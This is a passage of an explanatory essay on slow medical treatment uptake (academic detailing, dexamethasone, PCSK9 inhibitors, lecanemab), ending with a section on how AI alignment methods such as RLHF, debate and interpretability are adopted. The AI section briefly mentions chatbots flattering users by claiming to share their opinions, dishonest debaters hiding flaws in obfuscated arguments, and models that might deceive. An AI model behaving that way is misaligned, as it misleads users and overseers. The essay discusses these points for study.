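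Trials of efforts to start more patients on a treatment are the most relevant to slow uptake. The review includes the following examples, some of which combined visits with other measures.

| Treatment to increase | Where and when published | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Oxytocin to prevent bleeding after birth | 19 hospitals, Argentina and Uruguay, 2008 | Use rose by 67.5 points |
| Statins for vascular disease | 31 practices, Scotland, 2014 | Share of patients reaching the cholesterol target rose by 8.3 points |
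| Three kinds of heart failure drug | 37 doctors, Germany, 2008 | More patients on spironolactone's class, no increase for ACE inhibitors and similar drugs, or for beta-blockers |
| Childhood vaccines | 6 clinics, San Diego, 2015 | Up 7.6 points, compared with 4.4 in other clinics |
| Childhood vaccines | 189 practices, Houston area, 2007 | No difference |
| Statins and drugs against clots | 98 practices, Ireland, 2007 | No significant change |
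| Osteoporosis tests and drugs | 828 doctors, Pennsylvania, 2007 | No difference |
| Anticoagulants for an irregular heartbeat | 79 clinicians, Massachusetts, 2020 | No significant difference |
| Anticoagulants for an irregular heartbeat | 178 practices, England, 2020 | No change |

The table shows a much larger rise for oxytocin, an old generic drug, than for any other treatment. Birth attendants give it at a fixed moment in a hospital, where colleagues trained them individually and posted reminders. In the Scottish statin trial, pharmacists returned to practices every four months and searched their records for untreated patients. The Pennsylvania doctors had one session, and their patients received letters.

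One likely reason for the failures is that doctors may agree with the visitor but not think of the treatment when an eligible patient comes in weeks later. Soumerai and colleagues describe an American health plan whose computer reminded doctors of patients with untreated streptococcal throat infections. The untreated share fell from over 10 per cent to about 3 per cent, then returned to its old level as soon as the reminders stopped. Those doctors already knew what to do, so a visit to explain the evidence would probably have achieved little.

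### Costs and savings

In a 1986 economic analysis of the four-state trial, Soumerai and Avorn estimated that offering the programme to 10,000 doctors would cost Medicaid about $1 million and save it more than $2 million on drugs, in 1981 prices. The programme would therefore cost about $100 per doctor, or $50 per visit if each doctor had two, and save just over $200 per doctor.

The payer's net gain from one doctor is:

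Net gain = r × n × s − C

Here n is the number of prescriptions for the target drugs that the doctor would have written without the visits during the period their effect lasts, and r is the fraction of those that the visits prevent. The payer saves s on each prevented prescription, after paying for any substitute, and C is the cost of the visits. With r at 0.14 and C at $100, the gain depends mainly on n. The table uses an invented value of $10 for s.

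| Target prescriptions without a visit | Prevented (14%) | Saving | Net gain after $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7 | $70 | −$30 |
| 71 | 10 | $100 | $0 |
| 143 | 20 | $200 | $100 |
| 214 | 30 | $300 | $200 |

The third row reproduces the average saving in the analysis, and the last reproduces the result for the heaviest prescribers, where Medicaid would save about three dollars for every dollar spent. A programme could easily lose money if it visited every doctor, including those who rarely prescribed the drugs, or if its visits had a weaker effect. If the visits prevented only 5 per cent of prescriptions, Medicaid would save about $72 on the doctor in the third row, less than the visits cost.

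When a doctor stopped prescribing propoxyphene, Medicaid saved money, but so did other insurers and patients who paid for their own drugs. The analysis excluded these other savings, which make the programme a better investment for society but not for whoever funds it. An insurer that covers a tenth of a doctor's patients pays for the whole visit but keeps only about a tenth of the savings, a free-rider problem like the one generic makers face.

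A programme that increases the use of a good treatment is harder still to finance this way. The insurer pays for more drugs immediately but saves only later, if patients avoid a heart attack or a hospital stay. By then, many may have changed insurers. Avorn has warned people who run such programmes that clinical benefits can take years to appear and are harder to demonstrate when patients change insurers. He advised them to rely on clinical trials as evidence of the benefits and concentrate on making prescribing more appropriate.

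Savings on hospital care can still be large. Alosa Health's *FAQs* cite a 1996 evaluation of an Australian programme that aimed to keep older people out of hospital by encouraging safer prescribing of high-risk drugs. The evaluation estimated savings of five to six dollars for every dollar spent. Consultants produced the estimate, and Alosa Health sells this kind of service, so the figure should be treated as a favourable one.

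Soumerai and Avorn estimated that in the early 1980s the drug industry spent at least $5,000 a year per American doctor on sales visits. The academic programme would have cost a fiftieth of that, though it covered only three groups of drugs.

### Who pays for the visits

The main obstacle to academic detailing is that it generates no revenue, so a programme lasts only as long as someone keeps funding it.

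| Programme | Funder | Reach | Position in 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | PACE, the state's drug benefit for older residents | Visits to primary care doctors on a series of topics | Alosa Health still reported on its work there in August 2026 |
| Veterans Health Administration | The federal health system itself | 53% of primary care teams by the end of 2019, for opioids | Rome and colleagues described it as a nationwide programme in January 2025 |
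| Australia | Federal government | At its height, over half of primary care doctors | The national body closed after losing its grant in 2022 |

Pennsylvania's programme helps older people pay for prescriptions, largely with money from the state lottery. It has a direct interest in cheaper prescribing, but when a better drug keeps someone out of hospital, most of the saving goes to Medicare, which pays for most of these patients' hospital care. The programme has nevertheless covered long-term disease management, including four rounds of visits about diabetes between 2007 and 2016. According to *Can academic detailing move the needle for patients with diabetes*, nobody had evaluated the effect of those visits before that study.

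Alosa Health reports that over 95 per cent of the Pennsylvania clinicians its educators met said the visits affected their decisions. But the 1982 survey suggests that doctors are poor judges of what influences them, and clinicians who liked the visits may have been more willing to answer. Prescription records would be better evidence of the visits' effect.

The Veterans Health Administration pays for its patients' drugs and much of their hospital care, often for decades, so it gains more from better prescribing than most insurers would. In 2015 the White House required it to set up a national academic detailing programme in response to the opioid crisis. The agency's clinical pharmacists met primary care doctors for 20 to 60 minutes to discuss safer pain treatment and treatment for addiction, and to encourage them to prescribe naloxone, which can reverse an opioid overdose.

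Zhang (2025), in *Can Educational Outreach Improve Experts' Decision Making?*, compared primary care teams before and after their first visit with teams that had none. Naloxone prescribing rose by 200 per cent and opioid prescribing fell by 6.2 per cent, while patients reported no more pain than before. Zhang attributes a quarter of the system-wide rise in naloxone prescribing between 2015 and 2019, and 18 per cent of the fall in opioid prescribing, to the visits. The programme did not choose teams at random, so these estimates depend on the assumption that visited and unvisited teams would otherwise have followed the same trend.

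Zhang describes these effects as larger and longer-lasting than those found in other studies of drug company promotion. He thinks the setting helped, because the doctors were salaried and the whole organisation was trying to reduce overdoses. The comparison is therefore between a campaign backed by the doctors' employer and sales visits that doctors could ignore.

The benefit to patients is less clear. Emergency visits and hospital stays for severe events such as overdoses fell by about 2 per cent, a result of borderline statistical significance. Overdose deaths did not measurably change, but they were so rare that the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 12 per cent to a rise of about 15 per cent. Zhang's slides describe patient outcomes as "relatively unchanged". An earlier abstract of the same research, Zhang (2024), gives more weight to the fall in emergency visits and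 hospital stays. The title of an editorial on opioid addiction by Zhang, Trafton and colleagues (2026), *Academic detailing is effective at altering clinician practice and patient outcomes*, makes a stronger claim than the slides do.

Australia had perhaps the best conditions for such a programme. The federal government subsidises most prescription drugs and helps to pay for public hospitals, so it gains from both cheaper prescribing and fewer admissions. It funded a national body, NPS MedicineWise, to visit general practitioners across the country. The government nevertheless ended the grant in a 2022 budget decision and transferred some of the work to a federal safety commission, and NPS MedicineWise closed.

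The method survives in many places. NaRCAD, the American resource centre for academic detailing, was planning a 2026 conference with a workshop on using artificial intelligence to summarise evidence and record visits. But the scale remains small. Alosa Health reports more than 115,000 visits in 33 states over its history. The industry's more than 70,000 American sales representatives would pass that total in two days if each saw one doctor a day.

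### Does the payer bias the message?

An insurer that pays for detailing visits has a financial interest in getting doctors to prescribe less or choose cheaper drugs. Soumerai and Avorn acknowledged that the goals of highest quality and lowest cost may conflict. Two of the targets in their trial were poor treatments, so patients lost nothing when doctors stopped prescribing them. Cephalexin, another target, was a good antibiotic, and the main gain from prescribing less of it was financial.

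Educational campaigns can also aim to save money without emphasising it. In a campaign about the antibiotic cefazolin at a Boston hospital, the educators wrote a pamphlet that put more emphasis on how long the drug stays in the body than on its cost. The pharmacology may have been right, but a doctor who read only the pamphlet might not have realised that saving money was part of the aim. Doctors could judge such advice better if educators told them who was paying and what the payer stood to save.

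Many programmes separate their educators from the drug industry. Alosa Health, for example, does not let its staff or core advisers accept consulting fees from drug companies. This removes one conflict of interest, but not pressure from the insurers and public agencies that buy the visits. The best protection against that pressure is to publish the evidence behind each recommendation so that doctors can check it.

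A payer's interest is less one-sided than a seller's, because a seller gains from every extra prescription. An insurer that discourages a useful drug may have to pay for the hospital stay that follows, if it covers hospital care and the patient stays enrolled. Among payers, the risk of bias is therefore greatest for those that cover only drugs or whose members soon leave.

Organisations that pay for all of a patient's care have reason to choose academic detailing topics where the main gain is safety. ACP (2025) reports on a trial in a large integrated health system in California, in patients aged 75 and older whose diabetes was already well controlled. Doctors attended academic detailing sessions about reducing insulin and sulfonylureas, which can lower blood sugar dangerously, and giving patients an educational handout before an appointment led to less use of these drugs. Sulfonylureas are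 among the cheapest diabetes drugs, so the health system had little to gain from the lower drug bill alone.

Bias seems more likely to come from the choice of topic than from false statements about a drug. In *Academic detailing has a positive effect on prescribing*, a Texas health plan describes using visits to reduce the inappropriate prescribing and cost of cefixime, an antibiotic. Doctors had good reason to use less of it, because overuse makes bacteria resistant. But a plan that chooses topics by their expected savings will rarely pay for visits about an underused treatment that raises its drug bill this year and prevents heart attacks ten years later.

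## Cheap drugs that spread fast and promoted drugs that spread slowly

Dexamethasone, a generic steroid, became standard treatment for severe COVID-19 within months, although no company had much reason to promote it. PCSK9 inhibitors for high cholesterol and lecanemab for Alzheimer's disease were patented and backed by large companies, yet reached patients slowly. If promotion alone determined uptake, dexamethasone would have spread slowly and the other drugs quickly.

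### Dexamethasone and the RECOVERY trial

Dexamethasone is a steroid that reduces inflammation, and hospitals had used it for decades before the pandemic. In early 2020 doctors disagreed about giving steroids to COVID-19 patients. Steroids could reduce the inflammation that was damaging many patients' lungs, but they also weaken the body's defences against infection. A committee at the University of Pennsylvania's hospitals at first advised against routine use because studies of influenza had linked steroids to more deaths, according to *The Penn Medicine COVID-19 Therapeutics Committee*. Horby, Lim and colleagues (2021), whose trial settled the question, noted that many guidelines elsewhere gave the same advice.

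That trial, RECOVERY, tested several treatments at once in 176 organisations of Britain's National Health Service (NHS). Researchers at the University of Oxford coordinated it, and public bodies paid for most of it. The trial required little work from hospital staff. A website assigned each patient at random, the patient's own doctor prescribed the treatment, and staff filled in one online form when the patient left hospital, died or reached 28 days. RECOVERY enrolled 11,303 patients between 19 March and 8 June 2020. It assigned 2,104 of them to a low daily dose of dexamethasone for up to ten days and 4,321 to usual care alone.

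| Breathing support at the start | Died within 28 days, dexamethasone | Died within 28 days, usual care | Rate ratio, adjusted for age (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilator | 29.3% | 41.4% | 0.64 (0.51–0.81) |
| Oxygen only | 23.3% | 26.2% | 0.82 (0.72–0.94) |
| None | 17.8% | 14.0% | 1.19 (0.92–1.55) |
| All patients | 22.9% | 25.7% | 0.83 (0.75–0.93) |

Doctors therefore had to treat about eight patients on ventilators, or about 34 on oxygen, to prevent one death. Patients who needed neither gained nothing and may have been worse off.

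Adjusting for age makes the overall result look somewhat better. The death rate on dexamethasone was about 11 per cent lower than with usual care before the adjustment and 17 per cent lower after it. The dexamethasone group happened to be a year older on average, so the adjustment is reasonable, but the researchers added it only after they noticed the imbalance. *Dexamethasone for Inpatients With COVID-19 in a National Cohort* also points out that the trial was open-label and had no placebo. Neither problem could easily produce a difference of 12 percentage points in deaths among ventilated patients.

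The trial's steering committee stopped enrolling patients in the dexamethasone comparison on 8 June. The University of Oxford announced the result on 16 June in a press release, *Low-cost dexamethasone reduces death by up to one third in hospitalised patients* (2020). The government authorised the treatment for NHS patients on oxygen the same day, according to INGSA's *Dexamethasone approved for treatment of hospitalised COVID-19 patients* (2020). Mahase reported in the *BMJ* news article *Covid-19* that all NHS hospitals would receive instructions within 24 hours. A preliminary version of the journal article followed a month later.

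Närhi, Moonesinghe and colleagues (2022), in *Implementation of corticosteroids in treatment of COVID-19*, studied steroid use in 237 British hospitals. They confirm that national clinical guidance changed on the day of the announcement. In the week before it, 27.5 per cent of COVID-19 patients on oxygen received a steroid. Their interrupted time series shows an immediate jump from 29 to 49 per cent. Use kept rising until October and stood at 75 to 80 per cent in January 2021. Spironolactone, another cheap drug that spread without promotion, took two years to reach about 15 per cent of the heart failure patients studied in Ontario.

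Among patients with moderate or severe illness, 70 per cent of those aged 80 or over received a steroid, compared with 87 per cent of those under 50. Frailty and other illnesses did not fully account for the gap. Doctors had less excuse for it than they had with beta-blockers, because more than a fifth of the patients in the dexamethasone comparison were at least 80. They had better grounds for caution with pregnant women, 54 per cent of whom received a steroid, because the comparison had included only four pregnant women. Doctors also gave a steroid to about 15 per cent of patients with no record of needing oxygen, a group the drug was not meant for, though some of them probably needed one for another condition, such as asthma.

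### What stood in for a seller

Urgency can spread a drug quickly whether or not it works. In March 2020, almost half of American hospital patients with COVID-19 received hydroxychloroquine, a cheap malaria drug, before any large trial had tested it against the disease. Glasziou, Sanders and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical trials and their impact on policy during COVID-19*, report that its use fell to about 7 per cent in May, when the World Health Organization (WHO) halted its trial of the drug over safety concerns. Doctors with dying patients and no proven treatment were already looking for something to prescribe, so nobody had to promote the drug to get their attention.

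RECOVERY gave doctors a good reason to choose one drug. Researchers recorded more than 8,000 randomised trials related to COVID-19, but many were small, and by early 2022 only 17 per cent had reported results. A trial with thousands of patients and a clear effect on deaths was much easier to act on than dozens of small ones that disagreed.

Running the trial inside the NHS probably helped too. Staff across the country knew the trial because they had enrolled patients in it, much as many Canadian cardiologists knew ramipril from taking part in HOPE. But taking part in RECOVERY cannot have been essential, because hospitals outside Britain also responded quickly. At 720 sites in 49 countries, steroid use among patients on oxygen rose from 25–30 per cent in the first months of the pandemic to about 70 per cent by May 2021, according to Glasziou and colleagues.

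Britain and at least some of the fast-moving American hospitals had central guidance. *A learning health system approach to the COVID‐19 pandemic* describes a network of 22 hospitals whose treatment committee issued 45 versions of its guideline in just over 14 months. Dexamethasone use rose rapidly at about the time the first full results appeared online, and did not rise further when they were later published in a journal. A committee that doctors already consulted could change prescribing in days, which the ALLHAT educators had tried to do through several years of talks. However, the study had no comparison hospitals without such a committee, so it does not show how much of the rise was due to the guidance rather than to news of the results.

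The drug was also easy to obtain. HuffPost's *Lifesaving Coronavirus Drug Approved For Immediate Use By NHS* reported that a course cost the NHS about £5 and that Britain had stockpiled 200,000 courses. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Dexamethasone is ‘first drug’ to be shown to improve survival in COVID-19* reported that the government had banned exports and hoarding of the tablets in April and extended the ban to other forms on the day of the announcement. At £5 a course, the drug cost of preventing one death was about £40 for patients on ventilators and £170 for those on oxygen, so price gave payers no reason to object.

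Unlike diuretics, dexamethasone had no promoted rival to displace. It was the first drug shown to reduce deaths from COVID-19, and doctors could give it alongside remdesivir, Gilead's patented antiviral. The share of American hospital patients given remdesivir rose from about 5 per cent in May 2020 to 35 per cent in October, when a large WHO trial found no effect on deaths, and then to about 45 per cent in December. Promotion may have contributed, but the FDA had authorised remdesivir, and an earlier trial had found that patients recovered faster on it, which was still a reason to prescribe it.

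The British state thus did most of what a company does for a new drug. It paid for the trial, announced the result, secured the supply and told doctors whom to treat. It also had an unusually strong reason for a government to act on a single trial, because it was running hospitals that were short of beds and ventilators.

### PCSK9 inhibitors

PCSK9 is a protein that causes the liver to destroy the receptors that remove LDL cholesterol from the blood. A PCSK9 inhibitor blocks the protein, so the liver keeps more receptors and clears more cholesterol. The FDA approved the first two, evolocumab (Amgen's Repatha) and alirocumab (Sanofi and Regeneron's Praluent), in 2015. Both are injections, mainly for people whose cholesterol stays too high on statins. The companies had exclusive rights and promoted their drugs to cardiologists, who were already used to treating high cholesterol.

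The drugs cost $12,000 to $14,000 a year, compared with less than $100 for a generic statin, according to *Prescribing Patterns of Evolocumab and Alirocumab in Patients With Familial Hypercholesterolemia*. Insurers required doctors to justify each prescription before they would pay for it, a procedure called prior authorisation. They reportedly rejected nearly two in three prescriptions. Even when insurers approved a prescription, the patient could still have to pay a large share of the cost.

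Insurers can only reject a prescription that a doctor has written, so lack of awareness was not the main obstacle for these patients. A company might keep promoting a drug that few people receive because the promotion can still be very profitable. If one sales visit leads to one more prescription at $12,000 a year, and insurers approve a third of such prescriptions, the visit brings in an average of $4,000 in the first year, even though most of the patients go without the drug.

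The evidence was also incomplete at first, because the FDA had approved the drugs for lowering cholesterol, a surrogate outcome. In March 2017 the FOURIER trial showed that evolocumab reduced heart attacks, strokes and similar events by 15 to 20 per cent, and two American professional bodies then recommended PCSK9 inhibitors for patients with diseased arteries. *Trends in PCSK9 Inhibitor Prescriptions before and after the Price Reduction* followed such patients from 2015 to 2019 and found only a small increase in the number of eligible patients prescribed the drugs.

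In 2018 and early 2019 the companies cut their American list prices by about 60 per cent, to $5,850 a year. New prescriptions had begun to rise before then, so the cut cannot explain the whole increase. More clearly, it led fewer patients to stop treatment, probably because they and their insurers found it easier to keep paying. The new price was still about 60 times that of a statin, and insurers had little reason to approve the drug freely.

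Later studies suggest that more patients now stay on treatment. In 2016, 43 per cent of American patients in Medicare and one commercial plan stopped within 180 days, according to figures cited by *Treatment persistence, lipid lowering, and 3-year clinical outcomes*. *Adherence to PCSK9 Inhibitors in Clinical Practice* pooled observational studies and found that 21 per cent of American patients and 8 per cent of European patients stopped within a year. Where researchers recorded a reason, about a fifth of patients stopped because of cost and nearly half because of side effects, although the studies varied widely.

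Quarterly sales of Repatha almost doubled in two years, about a decade after the drug's launch. Sales reached $794 million in the third quarter of 2025, 40 per cent more than a year earlier (Amgen, 2025). A year later they were $1,085 million, a further rise of 37 per cent, which Amgen (2026) attributed mainly to volume. Beasley reports in *Le chiffre d'affaires d'Amgen au troisième trimestre progresse de 8 %* that Merck has since introduced a daily PCSK9 pill, Lipfendra.

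Sales figures do not show what share of eligible patients receive a PCSK9 inhibitor, and many in the United States and Europe still do not. The figures also do not show why growth picked up. Amgen promoted Repatha in both the slow and the fast years, so the fact that it was promoted cannot explain the change. Lower prices, better evidence and easier approval are plausible causes, but Amgen may also have promoted the drug more heavily. Without any promotion, early uptake might have been even slower.

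### Lecanemab

Lecanemab, sold as Leqembi, is an antibody that removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. It is for people in the early stage of the disease, who have mild cognitive impairment (memory or thinking problems that leave them largely independent) or mild dementia. The FDA gave it full approval in July 2023, and Medicare began to cover it more widely. The Japanese company Eisai and its American partner Biogen promote it together.

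Eisai hoped to have 10,000 Americans on lecanemab by the end of March 2024. *Disparities in Early Lecanemab Uptake Among US Medicare Beneficiaries* identified 1,725 people who had ever used it and 1,318 who were using it that month. Medicare covers most, though not all, Americans old enough to have Alzheimer's disease, so the company almost certainly fell far short of its target.

The users made up 0.2 per cent of the 842,192 Medicare patients diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease or mild cognitive impairment. Many of those patients were ineligible because they had advanced dementia or no amyloid in the brain, so the share of eligible patients who took the drug was higher. Even if only one in ten was eligible, that share would have been about 2 per cent.

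Lecanemab treatment requires testing beforehand and regular monitoring. *Clinical Use of Lecanemab at an Academic Medical Center* (Honig, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps at a New York clinic. Doctors confirm that the patient has early Alzheimer's disease, then look for amyloid with a PET scan or a sample of spinal fluid. An MRI scan checks for earlier bleeding in the brain, and most patients also have an optional genetic test. Patients then receive an infusion every two weeks, at first for 18 months, with further MRI scans to look for swelling or bleeding caused by the drug. Even if its doctors want to treat more people, a clinic cannot do so without enough specialists, scanners and infusion chairs.

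Differences in uptake within Medicare suggest that access was a serious problem. Uptake was 0.27 per cent among better-off patients and 0.01 per cent among the socioeconomically disadvantaged. It was 0.22 per cent in urban areas and 0.14 per cent in rural ones. White patients received the drug almost six times as often as Black patients. Differences in how early patients were diagnosed may explain part of these gaps, and doctors' awareness of the drug is unlikely to explain them all.

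Doubts about the benefit also made doctors reluctant to prescribe lecanemab. The main trial, Clarity AD, randomly assigned 1,795 patients to lecanemab or placebo. After 18 months both groups had declined, but the lecanemab group had declined 0.45 points less on an 18-point scale of dementia severity. Some specialists question whether patients or their families would notice such a difference. *Lifetime cost-effectiveness of lecanemab for early Alzheimer’s disease* estimated that, at $26,500 a year, the drug would cost about $409,000 for each additional year of life in good health, well above the paper's $150,000 limit for good value.

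The companies say the benefit grows with time. Eisai's *New Five-Year Lecanemab Data from Clarity AD Study Long-Term Extension* (2026) reports that patients treated for five years declined 2 to 2.5 points less than similar patients in two outside studies. But the comparison was not randomised, and it covered only 351 people, fewer than two-fifths of those first assigned to the drug. Patients who do well are more likely to continue treatment, so the true benefit may be smaller.

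The health system for American veterans was especially slow to use lecanemab. *Early Outcomes of Lecanemab for Alzheimer's Disease in the Veterans Health Administration* found that only 32 veterans began treatment between October 2023 and July 2024. Seven of them had brain swelling or bleeding on scans within seven months, and three had a stroke. The study had no comparison group and was too small to show whether the drug caused the strokes, but its results would be unlikely to reassure a hesitant doctor.

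Sales have grown quickly from this low start, reaching $121 million worldwide in the third quarter of 2025, 82 per cent more than a year earlier. Fierce Pharma's *Biogen boosts sales outlook on 'resilient' legacy MS franchise* still described a "slow growth trajectory". At the American launch price, the quarter's sales would pay for about 18,000 patients. The actual number was probably higher because some countries pay less, but it was still small compared with the millions of people who have Alzheimer's disease. The number of American prescribers grew by 14 per cent in that quarter, so the companies were still winning over new doctors.

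BioArctic, the Swedish company that helped develop Leqembi, reported quarterly sales of 18 billion yen in *Sales of Leqembi® totaled 18 billion yen in the third quarter 2025* (2025) and 32.2 billion yen a year later in *Sales of Leqembi totaled 32.2 billion yen in the third quarter 2026* (2026). The 79 per cent increase in yen sales covers many countries, so it does not measure uptake in any one of them.

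Eisai and Biogen have also tried to remove the need for infusions. In July 2026 the FDA approved a weekly injection that patients can take at home from the start of treatment, and Eisai planned to launch it in America in late August, according to the company's *FDA Approves LEQEMBI IQLIK® (lecanemab-irmb) Subcutaneous Injection as an Initiation Dose* (2026). The launch came too late to explain much of the growth up to September. Home injection should free infusion chairs and nurses, but patients will still need a confirmed diagnosis and MRI scans.

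### What promotion can change

Promotion can tell doctors about a treatment and make them more willing to prescribe it. It has much less power over the steps that follow. A simple model separates them:

U = w × a × k

Here U is uptake among eligible patients, and w is the share whose doctor wants to prescribe the treatment. Of those patients, a is the share who can get it paid for. Of the patients who can, k is the share whom a clinic has the staff and equipment to treat. The table shows what happens when promotion doubles w. The figures are invented, except for the approval rate for the expensive injection, which follows the rate reported for PCSK9 inhibitors.

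| Treatment | Doctor willing (w) | Payment approved (a) | Clinic able to treat (k) | Uptake | Uptake if w doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap generic tablet | 20% | 100% | 100% | 20% | 40% |
| Expensive injection | 20% | 33% | 100% | 7% | 13% |
| Infusion that requires scans | 20% | 80% | 20% | 3% | 6% |

If doctors were twice as willing to prescribe each treatment, another 20 in every 100 patients would get the tablet, but only about 7 more would get the injection and 3 more the infusion. If insurers approved every prescription for the injection, its uptake would triple to 20 per cent even if doctors were no more willing to prescribe it. Promotion can therefore help patients most when a treatment is cheap and easy to give, but companies have little reason to pay to promote such treatments.

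In practice the three shares affect one another. A doctor who has spent hours appealing refusals may stop prescribing the drug, so a low approval rate can also reduce willingness to prescribe. A company can raise the approval rate by helping with paperwork or covering the patient's share of the price. It can also cut the price, as Amgen did, or develop a form of the drug that is easier to give, as Eisai did. A generic has no owner with a reason to make such improvements, so a company with a financial interest in a drug can increase its uptake even where more sales visits would achieve little.

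Doctors are less willing to prescribe a drug when they doubt its benefit, but promotion should not always overcome that doubt. Sales visits might persuade more doctors to prescribe lecanemab, but they would not make it more effective. When a drug's benefit is small or uncertain, slow uptake may be the right response to the evidence.

The lack of commercial promotion should matter most for a cheap, well-tested treatment that any doctor could prescribe but whose benefit patients cannot feel. It should matter even more if companies are promoting another treatment for the same patients and nobody in authority checks what doctors prescribe. Beta-blockers after a heart attack met most of these conditions in New Jersey in the late 1980s, and so did diuretics after the ALLHAT trial. A published quality measure later partly substituted for commercial promotion of beta-blockers.

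Having no one to promote a drug should matter little when doctors are already looking for a treatment and a body they trust tells them what to use, as happened with dexamethasone. It should also make little immediate difference when the main obstacle is price, insurers' refusals or a shortage of scanners, because persuading more doctors would mostly add to the number of patients waiting.

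## Alignment methods with and without commercial value

An alignment method is a technique meant to make an AI system behave as its developers or users intend, or to check that it does. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind apply these methods to large language models, which are trained to predict the next word in huge amounts of text and can answer questions, write software or carry out longer tasks. Some methods also make a model more useful, so developers earn money by adopting them. Others only make harm less likely or easier to notice. The comparison with medicine raises the question of whether developers take longer to adopt a method that earns them nothing than one that earns them money, when the evidence for both is equally good.

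Doctors were slow to prescribe beta-blockers and diuretics even though large trials had already shown that they worked. Few alignment methods have evidence of that quality, so a developer that hasn't adopted one may just be waiting for proof.

The alignment tax is the lost performance, extra computing cost or delay that a developer accepts to use an alignment method. If a company has a second model check every answer before the user sees it, for example, the tax might be a 10 per cent larger computing bill and an extra second's wait for each reply.

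A company that cares only about profit should adopt a method if:

V + p × B > T

V is the extra revenue from a better product, and T is the tax, expressed in money. B is what the company itself would save through fewer lawsuits, fines and lost customers if the method worked, and p is the probability that it works. The figures below are invented and are in millions of dollars.

| Method | V | p | B | T | Net gain |
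|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improves the product | 50 | 0.5 | 20 | 10 | 50 |
| Earns nothing, unproven | 0 | 0.1 | 40 | 10 | −6 |
| Earns nothing, proven | 0 | 0.9 | 40 | 10 | 26 |
| Earns nothing, proven, but outsiders bear most of the harm | 0 | 0.9 | 5 | 10 | −5.5 |

A convincing trial is enough to make an alignment method worth adopting if the AI company itself would bear the harm from an accident. But when most of the harm would fall on other people, the company gains by not adopting even a proven method. The lack of anyone with a commercial interest in promoting the method is the real obstacle only in that second case, as it may have been for diuretics after ALLHAT.

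### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. In OpenAI's version, contractors first write good answers to a sample of prompts, and the model learns to imitate them. The model then produces several answers to each prompt and the contractors rank them. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts the rankings:

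P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(rA − rB)))

P is the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B, and rA and rB are their scores. Equal scores give 50 per cent, a one-point lead for A gives 73 per cent and a two-point lead gives 88 per cent. Finally, OpenAI adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. It subtracts a penalty from the score if the answers differ too much from the model's earlier ones, because the reward model is reliable only on answers like those people have ranked.

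Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published the approach in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They used it on simulated robots and video games, and people chose the better of two short clips. One robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such choices, which took a person less than an hour to make.

OpenAI later applied the method to GPT-3, its main language model, and called the result InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that people preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's about 85 per cent of the time. They even preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Many of the test prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so the result was close to a measure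 of what would sell.

Alignment took little computing and did little lasting harm to InstructGPT's performance. The model at first did worse than GPT-3 on some public tests of reading comprehension and translation, but OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary text prediction back into the training. The reinforcement learning stage used less than 2 per cent of the computing used to train GPT-3.

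OpenAI made InstructGPT models the default in its paid service in January 2022, about four and a half years after the 2017 paper. That November it released ChatGPT, trained in much the same way. By the end of 2023, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all described using RLHF. Delaney, Guest and Williams note in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) that RLHF began as a safety technique, but that its largest benefit to companies is making models much more helpful.

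Preference is a surrogate outcome, like the open arteries in the early comparison of t-PA with streptokinase. It measures whether people liked the answers, not whether the model is honest or safe. Delaney and colleagues point out that chatbots often claim to share a user's opinions, a fault that training on approval could easily make worse. Ratings also become less reliable as models take on work that raters can't fully understand, which researchers call the problem of scalable oversight.

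### Debate between models

Debate is one proposed answer to that problem. Irving, Christiano and Amodei described it in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), and two of them had also worked on the 2017 paper. Two copies of a model argue for opposing answers, and a human judge decides which is right. Suppose the judge must decide whether a long program contains a security flaw. The judge cannot read the whole program, but may be able to check a particular line if one debater points to it as the flaw. The method relies on false claims being easier to expose than to defend.

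The mathematical argument for debate comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing they require. A judge with limited time who hears from a single adviser can check answers only to problems in a class called NP. With two ideal debaters, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class mathematicians believe is much larger. But real debaters are not ideal, and a dishonest one can break a false argument into so many steps that its opponent knows something is wrong but cannot find where. This is known as the obfuscated argument problem. Eight years after the first paper on debate, theorists were still designing the method. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes progress on the obfuscated argument problem and proposes a new set of rules for debates.

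Experiments with human judges have become more encouraging. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested how accurately people with mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19 judged factual claims about it. Hearing a debate raised their accuracy by 6.9 per cent overall, while hearing from a single AI adviser (consultancy) lowered it by 1.3 per cent. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also found that debate improved people's judgements, using a design meant to exclude cases where the judge already knew the answer.

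The results for AI judges matter more for adoption, because training a model can require far more judgements than a company could pay people to make. The evidence on AI judges conflicts. In the COVID-19 experiment, AI judges that imitated people of particular backgrounds reached 78.5 per cent accuracy after a debate, against 70.1 per cent for the human judges. The 2026 study of weaker models found no comparable gain in most settings, and accuracy fell in some of them. But *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports a benefit from debate.

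It is unclear whether any developer has used debate to train a released model. Delaney and colleagues judged in 2024 that debate was too early in its development to help deployed systems, and expected companies to prefer methods that would benefit them sooner. But if debate let a company train models on work too complex for people to grade, it would help produce more capable products as well as safer ones, which would give the company a commercial motive to use it. Weak evidence therefore explains the slow adoption so far better than a lack of profit does.

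### Interpretability before release

Mechanistic interpretability is an attempt to translate the numbers inside a language model into concepts that people can understand. Developers can already read every number, but that doesn't show them what the model represents as true or how it produces its answers. If the method worked well, they could look for signs of deception inside the model instead of relying only on its output.

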